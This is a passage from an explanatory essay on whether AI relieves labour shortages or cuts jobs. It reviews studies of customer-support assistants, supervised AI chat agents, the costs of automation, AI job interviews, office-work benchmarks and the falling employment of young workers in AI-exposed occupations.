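Economists used to expect computers to take over routine tasks, meaning tasks that follow rules a programmer can write down. Bookkeeping was routine in this sense, and replying to an angry email was not. LLMs learn from examples instead of written rules, so they can do both. For an employer who is short of staff, how much of a task a person still has to do now matters more than whether the task is routine.

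AI can reduce that work to different degrees. With assistance, AI makes suggestions and a worker does the task. With supervised automation, AI does the task while a worker checks it or takes over when something goes wrong. With unsupervised automation, AI does the task and nobody checks.

Suppose a gas supplier receives 960 queries a day and each takes ten minutes. It needs 20 people working eight hours but can find only 17. If AI suggestions let each of them handle 15 per cent more queries, the 17 can answer almost all of them, and nobody loses a job. If AI writes the answers and workers spend an average of two and a half minutes on each, the supplier needs only five people, which ends the shortage but also removes the work of 12 employees. If AI answers alone, the supplier needs nobody for these queries.

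### Suggestions for support staff

The effects of AI are easier to measure in customer support than in most jobs because companies record every chat. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support agents at a large American company that sells business software. The company introduced an assistant built on GPT-3, an early LLM from OpenAI. The assistant followed each chat and suggested replies, which agents could send, edit or ignore. Agents received it at different times, so the economists could compare those who had it with those still waiting.

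Agents with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems per hour. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained the most, at about 30 per cent. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant. The most experienced agents worked slightly faster, but the quality of their chats fell a little.

The less skilled agents also began to write more like the best ones, so they seem to have picked up good habits from the assistant. Agents kept some of their gains even when the software broke down, which suggests they had learned from it. Newer staff became less likely to quit.

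A company that cannot find experienced support agents could therefore hire beginners and give them AI, or it could hire fewer people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on hiring or pay, and they note that firms may eventually look for AI that replaces agents altogether.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports smaller gains at Alibaba, the Chinese online shopping company. For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba gave a similar assistant to a random half of 5,940 agents who had worked there for less than a year. Chats became only 1.1 per cent shorter. Customers gave slightly better ratings but were just as likely to come back within three days with the same problem.

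The effect was small partly because agents used the suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats. But the researchers estimate that even if agents had used them in every chat, chats would have been only about 4 per cent shorter. The assistant mainly helped agents to identify the problem, which takes about half a minute of a chat that lasts nearly eight minutes.

In Alibaba's experiment, agents with poor ratings beforehand improved the most when they used the assistant, while those in the top fifth received lower ratings and had more customers return. Alibaba's agents handle several chats at once, and the best ones left customers waiting longer with the assistant. A company with many beginners would gain more from such a tool than one short of experts.

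### Chats that AI handles itself

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that Alibaba tested in August 2024 and that talked to customers directly. The AI could attempt chats about standard problems, and people handled all others. Each AI chat had a human supervisor, who could step in at any time. Monitoring software also passed the chat to the supervisor if the problem was too hard for the AI or the customer seemed upset.

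The experiment covered 647 workers, of whom 302 supervised the AI while handling their other chats. The table compares the 11,069 chats that AI began with similar chats that people handled from start to finish.

| How the chat went | Share of AI chats | Length of chat | Rating out of five | Customers returning with the same problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished it alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | −0.86 | No clear change |
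| Software called a worker because the problem was too hard | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software called a worker because the customer was upset | 8.6% | +40.8% | −0.93 | +6 points |
| Worker stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | +9.5% | −0.52 | −3 points (borderline) |

AI finished about a third of its chats alone. Customers were no more likely to come back for help after these chats than after chats with a person, so AI seems to have solved their problems just as well. But they rated the AI chats much lower, which the study attributes to how the AI communicated.

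The chats that AI did not finish used up much of the time it saved. If all chats would otherwise have been equally long, then for every 100 minutes of chat time, AI saved 23 by finishing some chats alone, but the others took 13 minutes longer in total. These figures measure customers' time in chats. The saving in staff time may be larger, because a worker can do something else while AI is talking. Workers who supervised AI also got slightly better ratings in the chats they handled themselves, probably because they switched between customers less.

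Supervisors did worst with customers who were already upset. They sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions than in other chats they took over, perhaps because they thought the conversation could not be rescued. Stepping in early worked better, but someone has to keep watching the chats, which reduces the savings from automation.

Fewer than one in ten chats were standard enough for AI to attempt. It finished 35 per cent of those, so fewer than four in every 100 chats ended without a worker taking over. LLMs have improved greatly since 2024, and AI could probably finish a much larger share today. The experiment is therefore more useful for understanding what happens when AI fails than for estimating how often it fails now.

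### Why the last few errors cost so much

Even when AI can do most of a task, automating all of it may not be worthwhile. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a model in which a firm chooses how accurate its AI should be. More accurate AI leaves less work for people, but each improvement requires more data, more computing and a larger AI model than the last. The firm stops when the next improvement would cost more than the wages it saves.

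In this invented example, a firm pays clerks 100,000 a year to sort letters.

| Share of the work AI does | Wages still to pay | Cost of the AI | Total cost for one firm | Total per firm if ten firms share the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 80% | 20,000 | 5,000 | 25,000 | 20,500 |
| 95% | 5,000 | 15,000 | 20,000 | 6,500 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 45,000 | 46,000 | 5,500 |

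A firm on its own does best with AI that handles 95 per cent of the letters. Raising that to 99 per cent would save 4,000 in wages but cost 30,000. If ten firms share the cost of the AI, the increase costs each firm 3,000, and 99 per cent becomes the cheapest choice.

Li and colleagues applied their model to computer vision, AI that recognises things in images. They estimated how accuracy rises with investment, and asked 3,778 workers and experts how accurate each task needs to be. The benefit of extra investment depends on how complex the task is. For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a part has a defect, a small system can save 80 per cent of the labour, while one with four times the data, five times the training and a model 20 times larger saves 91 per cent. For sorting images into 500 categories, the same increase raises the saving from 35 to 75 per cent.

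Li and colleagues examined 420 visual tasks in the US economy, such as checking X-ray images of luggage. If each firm had to develop its own system, automation would be worth its cost for only 10.8 per cent of the wages spent on these tasks, and usually only part of a task would be automated. They conclude that people and AI will often keep sharing tasks in the long run.

The paper's own figures make that conclusion doubtful for AI that many firms share. If one system served the whole economy, automation would be cost-effective for 99.6 per cent of the same wages, and automating the visual work completely would be cost-effective for 95.8 per cent. LLMs are closer to this case, since thousands of firms use the same few models. But each firm still has to connect the model to its own records and check that it follows the firm's procedures, and those costs are harder to share. The extent of automation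 will therefore probably fall between the firm-by-firm and economy-wide estimates.

The model also assumes that AI only needs to meet a required level of accuracy, and does not account for how serious each mistake is. A gas supplier might let AI answer billing questions unsupervised, but would keep a person handling reports of gas leaks even if AI made the same number of mistakes on both.

### Companies that hired people back

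Some employers cut staff too soon. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, began recruiting customer-service staff again in 2025, after its chief executive acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on a chatbot. Ford said in June 2026 that it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers because AI tools for quality control had not performed as expected. Bussewitz (2026) reports both cases in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants the laid-off worker back* and says it is hard to know how common such reversals are, partly because companies rarely publicise them.

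Surveys give higher figures than the known cases suggest. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) reports that in some studies about a third of companies that tried to replace workers with AI had rehired some of them or regretted the decision. A company can regret the decision without rehiring anyone, so the combined figure is weak evidence of how many jobs came back.

SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) describes a survey of 2,036 employed adults in the United States and Britain for SHL, a company that sells recruitment tests. Nearly one in five of the Americans said that an employer had replaced them with AI and later asked them to return. That share of all American workers would be about 30 million people, but Bussewitz puts the number affected by AI-related job cuts in the tens of thousands. Many respondents must have interpreted the question more loosely, so the survey cannot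 show how often AI fails to replace people.

Firms that rehired had automated the tasks they knew about and then found that the job contained others. Analysts who spoke to Bussewitz said that employers often overlook work missing from the job description, such as calming a tense team or spotting that a complaint is more serious than it sounds. Companies also tend not to write down how they do data processing or bookkeeping, so AI has no reliable procedure to follow.

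### Interviewing job applicants

AI can also conduct job interviews, which seem to depend on human judgement. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel tested AI voice agents as interviewers of applicants for real jobs. The experiment covered 67,056 eligible applications, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment. The recruitment firm randomly assigned 53,660 of them to an AI or a human interviewer and let the remaining applicants choose. Human recruiters then assessed every interview, along with a standard test, and decided whom to hire.

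Applicants interviewed by AI were 12 per cent more likely to receive an offer, 18 per cent more likely to start the job and 17 per cent more likely to be working there 30 days later. The last two figures are almost equal, so new staff stayed about as often whether AI or a person had interviewed them. Professional recruiters had not expected these results. The interview transcripts show that AI drew out more information relevant to hiring, according to the abstract of *Voice AI in Firms*.

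eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that nearly four in five applicants who had a choice picked the AI. Technical faults disrupted about 7 per cent of its interviews, and recruiters took about twice as long to review them. Automating one task therefore created more work in the next. The firm could still save time overall. If an interview takes 20 minutes and a review five, a recruiter who only reviews spends ten minutes on each applicant instead of 25.

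This is supervised automation, since people made every decision. It may ease shortages by saving recruiters' time and by helping employers hire more of their applicants. The second benefit exists only if the employer has posts that would otherwise stay empty. Otherwise, each extra offer to someone AI interviewed replaces an offer to another applicant, and no additional vacancy is filled.

### Tests of whole pieces of office work

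Most office workers do not have one repeated task that researchers can time. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test from OpenAI, instead compares AI with professionals on pieces of work from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. The professionals have an average of 14 years' experience. AI does the same tasks, and judges compare the two results without knowing which is which. The score is the share of tasks in which they rate AI's work at least as good as the professional's.

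Scores have risen quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored 13.7 per cent (BusinessGhana, *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans in a wide range of jobs*). The best model in September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6 per cent (Axios, *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work*, 2025). By December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9 per cent (Arora, *GDPVAL*, 2025). OpenAI has since released several stronger models, so that figure is out of date.

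The professional's work was still better than AI's in 29 per cent of cases, and an employer does not know in advance which cases those will be, so a score of 70.9 per cent does not mean that AI can do 70.9 per cent of the jobs. Suppose a task takes a person seven hours, checking AI's version takes one hour, and the person has to redo 29 per cent of the tasks from scratch. The person then spends about three hours per task on average. The employer still needs the person, but for fewer than half the hours to get the same amount of work done.

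The test also gives AI a clear request and the files it needs. In an actual job, someone has to find out what the client wants, notice when a file is missing and take responsibility for the result. AI can therefore have a large lead on a single document while people still do most of the occupation's other tasks.

Clerical work often involves moving between several programs, such as copying an order from an email into an accounting system. OSWorld 2.0 tests whether AI can operate a computer in this way. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a 2026 model, gives a score of 72.6 per cent at about 40 minutes per task, up from 65.7 per cent at about 75 minutes for the company's previous model. If the score is roughly the share of tasks that AI completes correctly, a clerk who hands over 20 tasks would get five or six back wrong. The clerk would need to check the results but would still be spared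 a large amount of work.

### How job adverts have changed

Job adverts show what work employers want people to do now that AI can do some of it. In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) analysed a sample of 9.4 million American online job adverts from January 2021 to June 2025. They used an LLM to list the tasks in each advert and judge whether AI could greatly reduce the time each task takes. This let them measure AI exposure for each advert, whereas most earlier studies used one figure for a whole occupation.

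Average exposure rose until early 2022, fell during 2023 and then partly recovered. The average can fall because highly exposed jobs make up a smaller share of the posts advertised, or because the jobs themselves become less exposed. Suppose an insurer advertises 60 posts for claims clerks, with an exposure of 0.6, and 40 for inspectors who visit damaged houses, with an exposure of 0.1. The average is 0.40. If it later advertises for 40 clerks and 60 inspectors, the average falls to 0.30, although neither job has changed. If it also drops copying from the clerks' duties and their exposure falls to 0.5, the average falls to 0.26.

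From the third quarter of 2023, employers' shift towards advertising jobs less exposed to AI accounted for 52 per cent of the fall in exposure, changes to the tasks within jobs accounted for 39 per cent, and the two happening together accounted for the rest. Most of the change among senior jobs came from employers advertising different jobs, while the change among junior jobs came from both different jobs and different tasks within them.

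The method shows how job adverts changed but not why. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, and hiring slowed at the same time in technology and finance, where exposure to AI is high. This could explain much of the move towards other jobs. It does less to explain why the tasks listed for the same kind of job changed, so that change is better evidence that employers were responding to AI.

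The loss of work is clearer in translation and writing. Wang, Wei and Wang, reviewing earlier research, report that studies of online freelance markets generally find lower demand or earnings for both since generative AI arrived. A client who buys one translation can replace the freelancer as soon as AI's version is good enough, whereas an employer has to reorganise an employee's whole job before it can save a salary.

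In an early experiment that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, programmers with an AI assistant finished a set task about twice as fast as those without one. Employers have still kept hiring programmers, though more slowly, according to *AI will transform work. Demographics will define the labour market*, a World Economic Forum essay from the recruitment companies Recruit and Indeed. Cheaper software can lead customers to order more of it, which supports demand for programmers. This effect is less likely in work such as processing insurance claims.

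### Do these tasks match the vacancies?

The adverts also show that AI can help least in hotels and restaurants, retail, and transport and warehousing, where Wang, Wei and Wang found the lowest exposure. They found the highest in finance and insurance, professional services, and information. Their measure covers only generative AI, so it leaves out driverless lorries and shelf-stacking robots. But the pattern matches the Dutch survey, in which information and communication firms aimed for automation far more often than hotels and restaurants.

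Hiring Lab has projected what this could mean for the United States by combining forecasts of retirement and immigration with two assumptions about AI, one in which it mostly replaces workers and one in which it mostly helps them. The table shows projected unemployment in 2032 if AI mostly replaces workers.

| Sector | Projected unemployment rate in 2032 |
|---|---|
| Information | 21.2% |
| Financial activities | 11.8% |
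| Professional and business services | 10.7% |
| Education and health | 4.9% |
| Wholesale, transport and utilities | 4.5% |
| Construction | 4.2% |
| Retail | 4.0% |

The first three sectors together had an unemployment rate of about 4 per cent in 2025, and many graduates want to enter them. Hiring Lab expects the worst shortages in construction, health care and government, where it thinks AI will help least. Even in this scenario, AI causes only 27 per cent of the fall in employment by 2032, and ageing and low immigration cause the rest.

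These figures follow largely from what the economists assumed. They gave AI almost no effect in retail and hospitality, so their model could not have shown that AI relieves shortages there. They also assumed that construction needs people on site who can solve unexpected problems. That is reasonable today, but the projection runs to 2040, and better robots could make it wrong. The finding about moves between jobs is more dependable because it uses actual careers. Among American nurses, 68 per cent came from another nursing job, so an unemployed insurance clerk is unlikely to fill a hospital vacancy soon.

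Computing is the main exception to the mismatch, because the OECD lists ICT specialists among the workers its members lack most, and AI can write code. Whether AI fills these vacancies depends on which programmers are missing. If an employer wants someone to design a system and take responsibility for it, AI that writes code helps its experienced staff do more. The employer then needs fewer extra people, and the easiest posts to do without are those for beginners, which were not the ones it had trouble filling.

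AI can also help in physical jobs by doing their paperwork. Suppose nurses on a hospital ward spend a quarter of each shift on records, and AI halves that time. Every eight nurses would then gain as many hours as a ninth would work, enough to make up for one unfilled post in nine. But even if AI did all the paperwork, nurses would still have to do the other three-quarters of their work.

Computer vision has the same limit. Li and colleagues estimate that it could profitably take over 24 per cent of airport security screeners' working time, one of the highest figures for any occupation, and about 14 per cent of lifeguards'. AI can spot a suspicious shape in a suitcase or a swimmer in trouble, but someone still has to open the suitcase or rescue the swimmer. Across the US economy, they estimate that the visual work worth automating accounts for less than 4 per cent of pay.

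### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

Automating the physical jobs that employers cannot fill requires machines that can move, and nursing homes are a demanding place to try them. Japan has too few care workers, and local governments there have subsidised robots for nursing homes, including devices that help staff lift residents and sensors that monitor residents in bed.

In *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (2021), Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka studied how robots affect nursing home staff. Homes that buy robots may be richer than others, or in greater need of workers, so the economists used regional differences in subsidies as an instrumental variable. A generous subsidy gives a home a reason to buy robots regardless of its staffing.

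Robots led nursing homes to employ more people, and the increase came from care workers and nurses on flexible contracts. The homes also had less difficulty keeping their staff. The monthly pay of regular nurses fell, which the economists think reflects a lighter workload. Robots can therefore relieve a shortage without replacing anybody, by making a tiring job easier to stay in. But each of these robots did only a small part of the work, and a machine that could wash, dress and lift a resident by itself might affect hiring very differently.

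## Is AI reducing jobs for young workers?

Entry-level office workers do much of the work that AI does best. Since late 2022, employment among young Americans has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment among experienced workers in the same occupations has not. Economists disagree about how large the decline is and how much of it AI has caused.

### The gap in American payrolls

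The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which handles payroll for over 26 million American workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that used ADP from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much an LLM could speed up their tasks and divided the ranking into fifths.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grown by about 10 per cent in the other three fifths. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed two fifths had grown by about 10 per cent. The number of young software developers and customer service staff fell, while the number of young home health aides rose.

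The economists summarise this as a shortfall of 19 per cent. Suppose 1,000 young people work in exposed jobs and 1,000 in other jobs. The number in exposed jobs then falls to 890, while the number in other jobs grows to 1,100. If exposed jobs had kept pace, they would also employ 1,100 young people, so they are 210 short, which is 19 per cent of 1,100.

The measure can count the same person twice. If 100 young people who would have taken exposed jobs take other jobs instead, exposed jobs fall from 1,000 to 900 and other jobs rise from 1,000 to 1,100. The measured shortfall is then 18 per cent, although all 2,000 people have work. In the ADP data, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9 per cent, because growth in other occupations made up for about two-thirds of the loss in exposed ones.

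The payroll data show no sign of job losses across the whole economy. Employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent over the period, and by about 4 per cent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

Firms mostly hired fewer beginners rather than dismissing them. Hiring and departures have both slowed since 2022 in every age group. Young workers' departures fell at least as much in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed fifth, so dismissals cannot explain the employment gap. Base pay has hardly diverged between more and less exposed occupations, but it leaves out bonuses and shares, which matter most in the highly paid occupations that AI affects.

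The same economists also used Anthropic's records of what people ask Claude to do, to separate occupations where users mostly hand over whole tasks from those where they mostly work on tasks with Claude. Employment of young people fell in the first group but not in the second. For each standard deviation, or typical step, toward handing tasks over, employment at ages 22 to 25 grew about 10 percentage points less, and the effect was smaller in each older group. A rise in interest rates or a move to remote work would not obviously produce this pattern, so the pattern is some of the best evidence that AI itself matters. But Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar pattern in a government survey with estimates too imprecise to rule out chance.

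### What makes the gap smaller

Occupations more exposed to AI also differ from others in many other ways. The table compares employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, before and after Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for some of these differences. It covers firms that were ADP payroll clients from 2018.

| Differences taken into account | Gap by June 2026 (percentage points) | Could it be chance? |
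|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | Very unlikely |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | Very unlikely |
| Remote work | 15.2 | Very unlikely |
| Share of graduates | 9.1 | Borderline |
| All three | 8.0 | Yes |

Accounting for sensitivity to interest rates makes no difference here, but the measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods. It could miss the effect of the 2022 rate rises on software or finance.

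Adjusting for education halves the gap. If AI is good at what people learn from textbooks, it will affect graduate occupations most, and the adjustment will remove part of AI's effect. If something else hurt graduate jobs, such as the disruption of schooling in the pandemic, the adjustment is right. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the estimates with and without it as the ends of a range. Education cannot explain the whole gap, because exposed occupations where fewer than 30 per cent of staff have degrees also lost young workers.

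A more serious caveat is that firms using ADP are larger than average and have a larger share of their staff in exposed work. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13.2 percentage points in the payrolls but only 2.2, which could be chance, in the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. In professional, information and financial services the gaps in the two sources are similar, at 21 and 23 points. The sources conflict in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people in exposed occupations well ahead. Changes in the survey's weights may explain part of the conflict. The 19 per cent figure is therefore a better guide to business offices than to the whole economy.

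Government payroll records provide independent evidence of a sizeable fall in young workers' employment. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the fifth of industries and states most exposed to AI fell by 12 per cent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because firms hired fewer of them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) also explain in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that their estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring became more sensitive to technical choices after they improved their data.

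### Similar gaps after earlier recessions

If young people in the same industries also fell behind before LLMs existed, AI is not needed to explain why young people have fallen behind now. Meng and Chen tested this with government records from 21 states. They sorted industries by AI exposure and tracked employment at ages 22 to 24 and 35 to 44 during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, and from 2022 to late 2025. The table gives their results converted into percentages.

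| Change in employment | 2001 recession | 2008–09 recession | 2022 to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed industries | −10.2% | −22.8% | −13.3% |
| Young, other industries | +6.4% | −8.6% | +8.5% |
| Older, exposed industries | −6.6% | −7.4% | +2.3% |
| Older, other industries | −6.3% | −9.6% | +7.1% |
| Extra loss for the young in exposed industries | −15.5% | −17.6% | −16.3% |

The last row shows how much further young workers fell behind in exposed industries than older workers did. This difference is almost the same in all three periods. Industries such as software and finance seem to reduce jobs for beginners whenever they cut back, whatever the reason.

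The rest of the table partly supports Brynjolfsson and colleagues. In both recessions, older workers in exposed industries lost jobs too. This time they did not, and employment in other industries grew for both young and older workers. Meng and Chen also examined 30 periods outside the 2008–09 recession, and in nearly all of them the extra loss for young workers was below 8 per cent. Young people in exposed industries have therefore had a recession-sized setback without a general recession. That is consistent with an effect of AI or with a slump limited to a few sectors. When Meng and Chen randomly shuffled the exposure scores among industries in the same broad sector, a gap this large appeared about 12 per cent of the time.

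In their household survey data, which run to September 2026, the change comes much later. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations kept pace with that of their peers until mid-2025, then fell about 12 per cent behind. The gap opened because employment grew by 8 per cent among other young people while hardly changing in the exposed occupations. The result is fragile, because the gap shrinks to about 2 per cent when every combination of occupation, state and month is given equal weight.

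Meng and Chen also complicate the finding that firms hire less instead of dismissing more. If jobs that start and end within the same quarter are counted, departures account for about four-fifths of young workers' relative loss in the government records. If only people still employed at the end of the quarter count as hires, reduced hiring accounts for about three-fifths. Neither method distinguishes dismissals from resignations.

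### Remote work as a rival explanation

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that economists have mistaken the effect of working from home, which spread shortly before ChatGPT was released, for the effect of AI. Occupations in which people can use AI tend to be ones in which they can work from home. Software developers and management consultants can do both, for example, while electricians and janitors can do little of either. Rankings of occupations by how much they can use AI and by how much they can be done at home have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that the rankings were identical.

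Remote work could hurt beginners because they need supervision and learn from the people around them. Lambert and Schindler cite a study of software engineers who received 18.3 per cent more feedback when they sat near their colleagues. Experienced recruits are more attractive to a manager who has to arrange a video call to answer every small question.

A study of 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025 found that exposure to remote work and exposure to AI, taken separately, each predicted a fall in the share of new hires who were beginners. When the researchers included both in the same analysis, the estimated fall for remote work changed little, from 1.69 to 1.42 percentage points, while the estimate for AI shrank from 1.34 to 0.41. By 2025, the effect of remote work was large enough, compared with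 carpenters, to shift about one in every 20 new financial analyst hires from junior to senior.

Firms' actual behaviour is consistent with this. Companies that advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later reduced the share of openings for beginners by 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points more than similar companies did.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that accounting for remote work removes little of the gap in the payroll data. The gap also appears in jobs that people cannot easily do at home, such as bank teller, receptionist and filing clerk. When they copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. They think the results differ because of the data. Lambert and Schindler took their hires from online professional profiles and judged seniority partly from the position, while the payroll study used age.

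Comparing two measures that overlap so much is also a problem because the more accurate one tends to absorb the effect of both. Lambert and Schindler simulated this and found that random errors in the AI measure would rarely have misled them, but the errors may not be random. Their AI measure estimates what LLMs could do, while the remote work measure reflects what employers offered in job adverts. Occupations in which firms could use AI but don't would therefore weaken the estimated effect of AI but not that of remote work.

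The two explanations may also be connected. David Deming, an economist at Harvard, suggests in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the pandemic broke junior jobs into separate pieces of screen work, which AI could then take over. A manager who already sends a junior analyst written instructions and receives a file in return can send the same instructions to an AI model. Lambert and Schindler also do not rule out large effects of AI, since their data end in 2025 and they compare only beginners with experienced staff.

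### When the decline began

Deming told OPB in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that he doubts AI started the decline, because junior hiring began to fall about six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Payroll data also show that exposed occupations were already weakening before then.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute much of the early fall to the end of a boom. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom by November 2022. The fall since then has taken relative employment about 17 points below its 2018–19 level, which a return to normal would not explain. The decline also continued after interest rates had stopped rising.

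The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, where the three economists work, says of an earlier version of the study that, with the fullest adjustments, the declines become statistically significant only in 2024. It attributes the earlier declines largely to other causes. 2024 is a more believable starting date for AI's effect than ChatGPT's release, since few firms could have reorganised their hiring around a chatbot within weeks.

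The OECD tested that later date. It estimated from LinkedIn data on the hiring of AI specialists that firms began to use LLMs intensively between mid-2023 and early 2024. If LLMs were the main cause of young graduates' difficulties, unemployment among them should have started to rise faster around then. But the gap in unemployment between young graduates and everyone else was already widening before the pandemic, and it showed no turning point in any country the OECD analysed. For young people without degrees, the gap began to widen in the United States in early 2024, but it stayed flat in Canada and the euro area and narrowed in Australia. Neither job adverts for exposed occupations nor American adverts for junior posts showed a break at the end of 2023.

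This is good evidence that LLMs did not start the problem, but weaker evidence that they have not made it worse, because firms adopt AI gradually and a gradual effect would not produce a visible turning point. Job adverts may also have become a less reliable measure of hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research in which generative AI led employers to post more adverts for jobs they were less serious about filling.

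### Unemployment among graduates

Unemployment among new American graduates was 5.6 per cent in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. But Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment relative to other people's, according to Rost and Stephany's *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026).

Comparisons between graduates and other young people can also mislead. InContext's *What's behind the decreasing college graduate unemployment advantage?* attributes much of graduates' shrinking advantage to young non-graduates leaving the labour force, which lowers the non-graduate unemployment rate and makes graduates look worse off by comparison.

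The unemployment rate can also miss the kind of harm that payroll data suggest. A graduate who wanted a job in marketing and took one in a café counts as employed. American statistics assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so a graduate who has never had a job is not counted in any occupation's figures. Fairlie and Wu's finding is therefore compatible with the payroll gap if young people who cannot enter exposed occupations find other work.

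Graduates may not be the group most affected. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski and Lee, 2025) found that unemployment among graduates who had last worked in occupations more exposed to AI rose by 0.55 percentage points, and by about as much in each age group. But the number of graduates employed in these occupations grew, and the fall in employment was concentrated among young people without degrees. This agrees with the ADP result for occupations that employ few graduates.

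In *Class of 2026*, the Economic Policy Institute blames low hiring across the economy, which hurts anyone looking for a first job. Low hiring could produce part of the payroll gap, because workers in exposed occupations more often start at 22 or later, after university, and so depend on hiring at those ages. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap at ages 18 to 21 and in jobs that do not need a degree, where starting ages differ less between exposed and other occupations. Low hiring may explain why all young people are struggling, but it doesn't easily explain why those in exposed occupations are struggling more.

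### Firms and workers that use AI

All of these studies infer the effect of AI from an occupation's or industry's exposure. Some researchers have instead identified who uses it.

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, 2025) uses CVs and job adverts from the United States. It treats a firm as an adopter if the firm advertised for people to build generative AI into its work. According to Lambert and Schindler, the study found that junior employment fell at adopters because they hired fewer juniors, not because of departures or promotions.

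In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard linked Danish surveys about AI use to official records of pay and hours. They found little effect on either two years after ChatGPT's release. According to Meng and Chen, a 2026 version of the paper reports no decline in early-career employment that is specific to AI adopters.

These results are less contradictory than they look. An American firm that recruits specialists to build AI into its work has made a large commitment, while a survey of AI use can include workers who occasionally draft an email with a chatbot. The earnings and hours of people who already have jobs are also weak evidence about people whom firms never hired. The Danish result on early careers is harder to explain, but the data may be too early to show an effect, because the American household survey showed almost no gap until mid-2025.

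The American result has its own weakness, because firms choose whether to adopt AI. Suppose a software company loses customers, stops recruiting juniors and hires an AI engineer to cut costs. A researcher would see AI adoption followed by fewer juniors, although the lost customers caused both. Comparing adopters with other firms can also understate the effect of AI, because an adopter may take business from a competitor that then stops hiring.

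Meng and Chen cite research by Baird and colleagues that links companies' use of Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers, to more hiring of entry-level software engineers. By contrast, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment among young people in jobs exposed to AI fell most, by about 19 per cent, in the American states where people use Claude most. These states also have many technology firms, so this is only weak evidence that AI reduced employment.

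### Evidence from Europe

In Germany, Arntz and colleagues (2026) found slightly lower employment among people aged 20 to 29 where AI exposure was higher, but after they accounted for remote work and the country's recession, the difference could have been due to chance. Rost and Stephany report that Arntz and colleagues see the recession as the main cause of young Germans' difficulties.

Lodefalk and colleagues (2026) found that employment weakened for young Swedes in occupations exposed to AI, as it did for young Americans. Seniority rules make the Swedish result harder to interpret. If the law encourages employers to keep their longest-serving staff, most of the people who lose their jobs will be young, whether the cause is AI or a fall in orders.

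Palladino and colleagues (2026) analysed French records of permanent contracts and found both less hiring and fewer contract terminations among young people in highly exposed jobs. Young people find it harder to get such a job, but those who already have one are more likely to keep it. The American payrolls show a similar pattern of slow hiring and slow departures.

In the United Kingdom, Klein Teeselink (2025) found that firms highly exposed to AI cut employment, mainly in junior positions. Lambert and Schindler studied four countries. After they accounted for remote work, the UK was the only one where AI exposure still predicted a significant fall in junior hiring, and it did so in only one of two comparisons.

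Ando and colleagues (2026) examined online job adverts in 110 economies. After ChatGPT's release, adverts for occupations exposed to AI fell relative to others, but not significantly more for junior posts than for senior ones. Outside the United States, the evidence that hiring has fallen in exposed occupations is therefore stronger than the evidence that beginners are worst affected.

### Why beginners may be hit first

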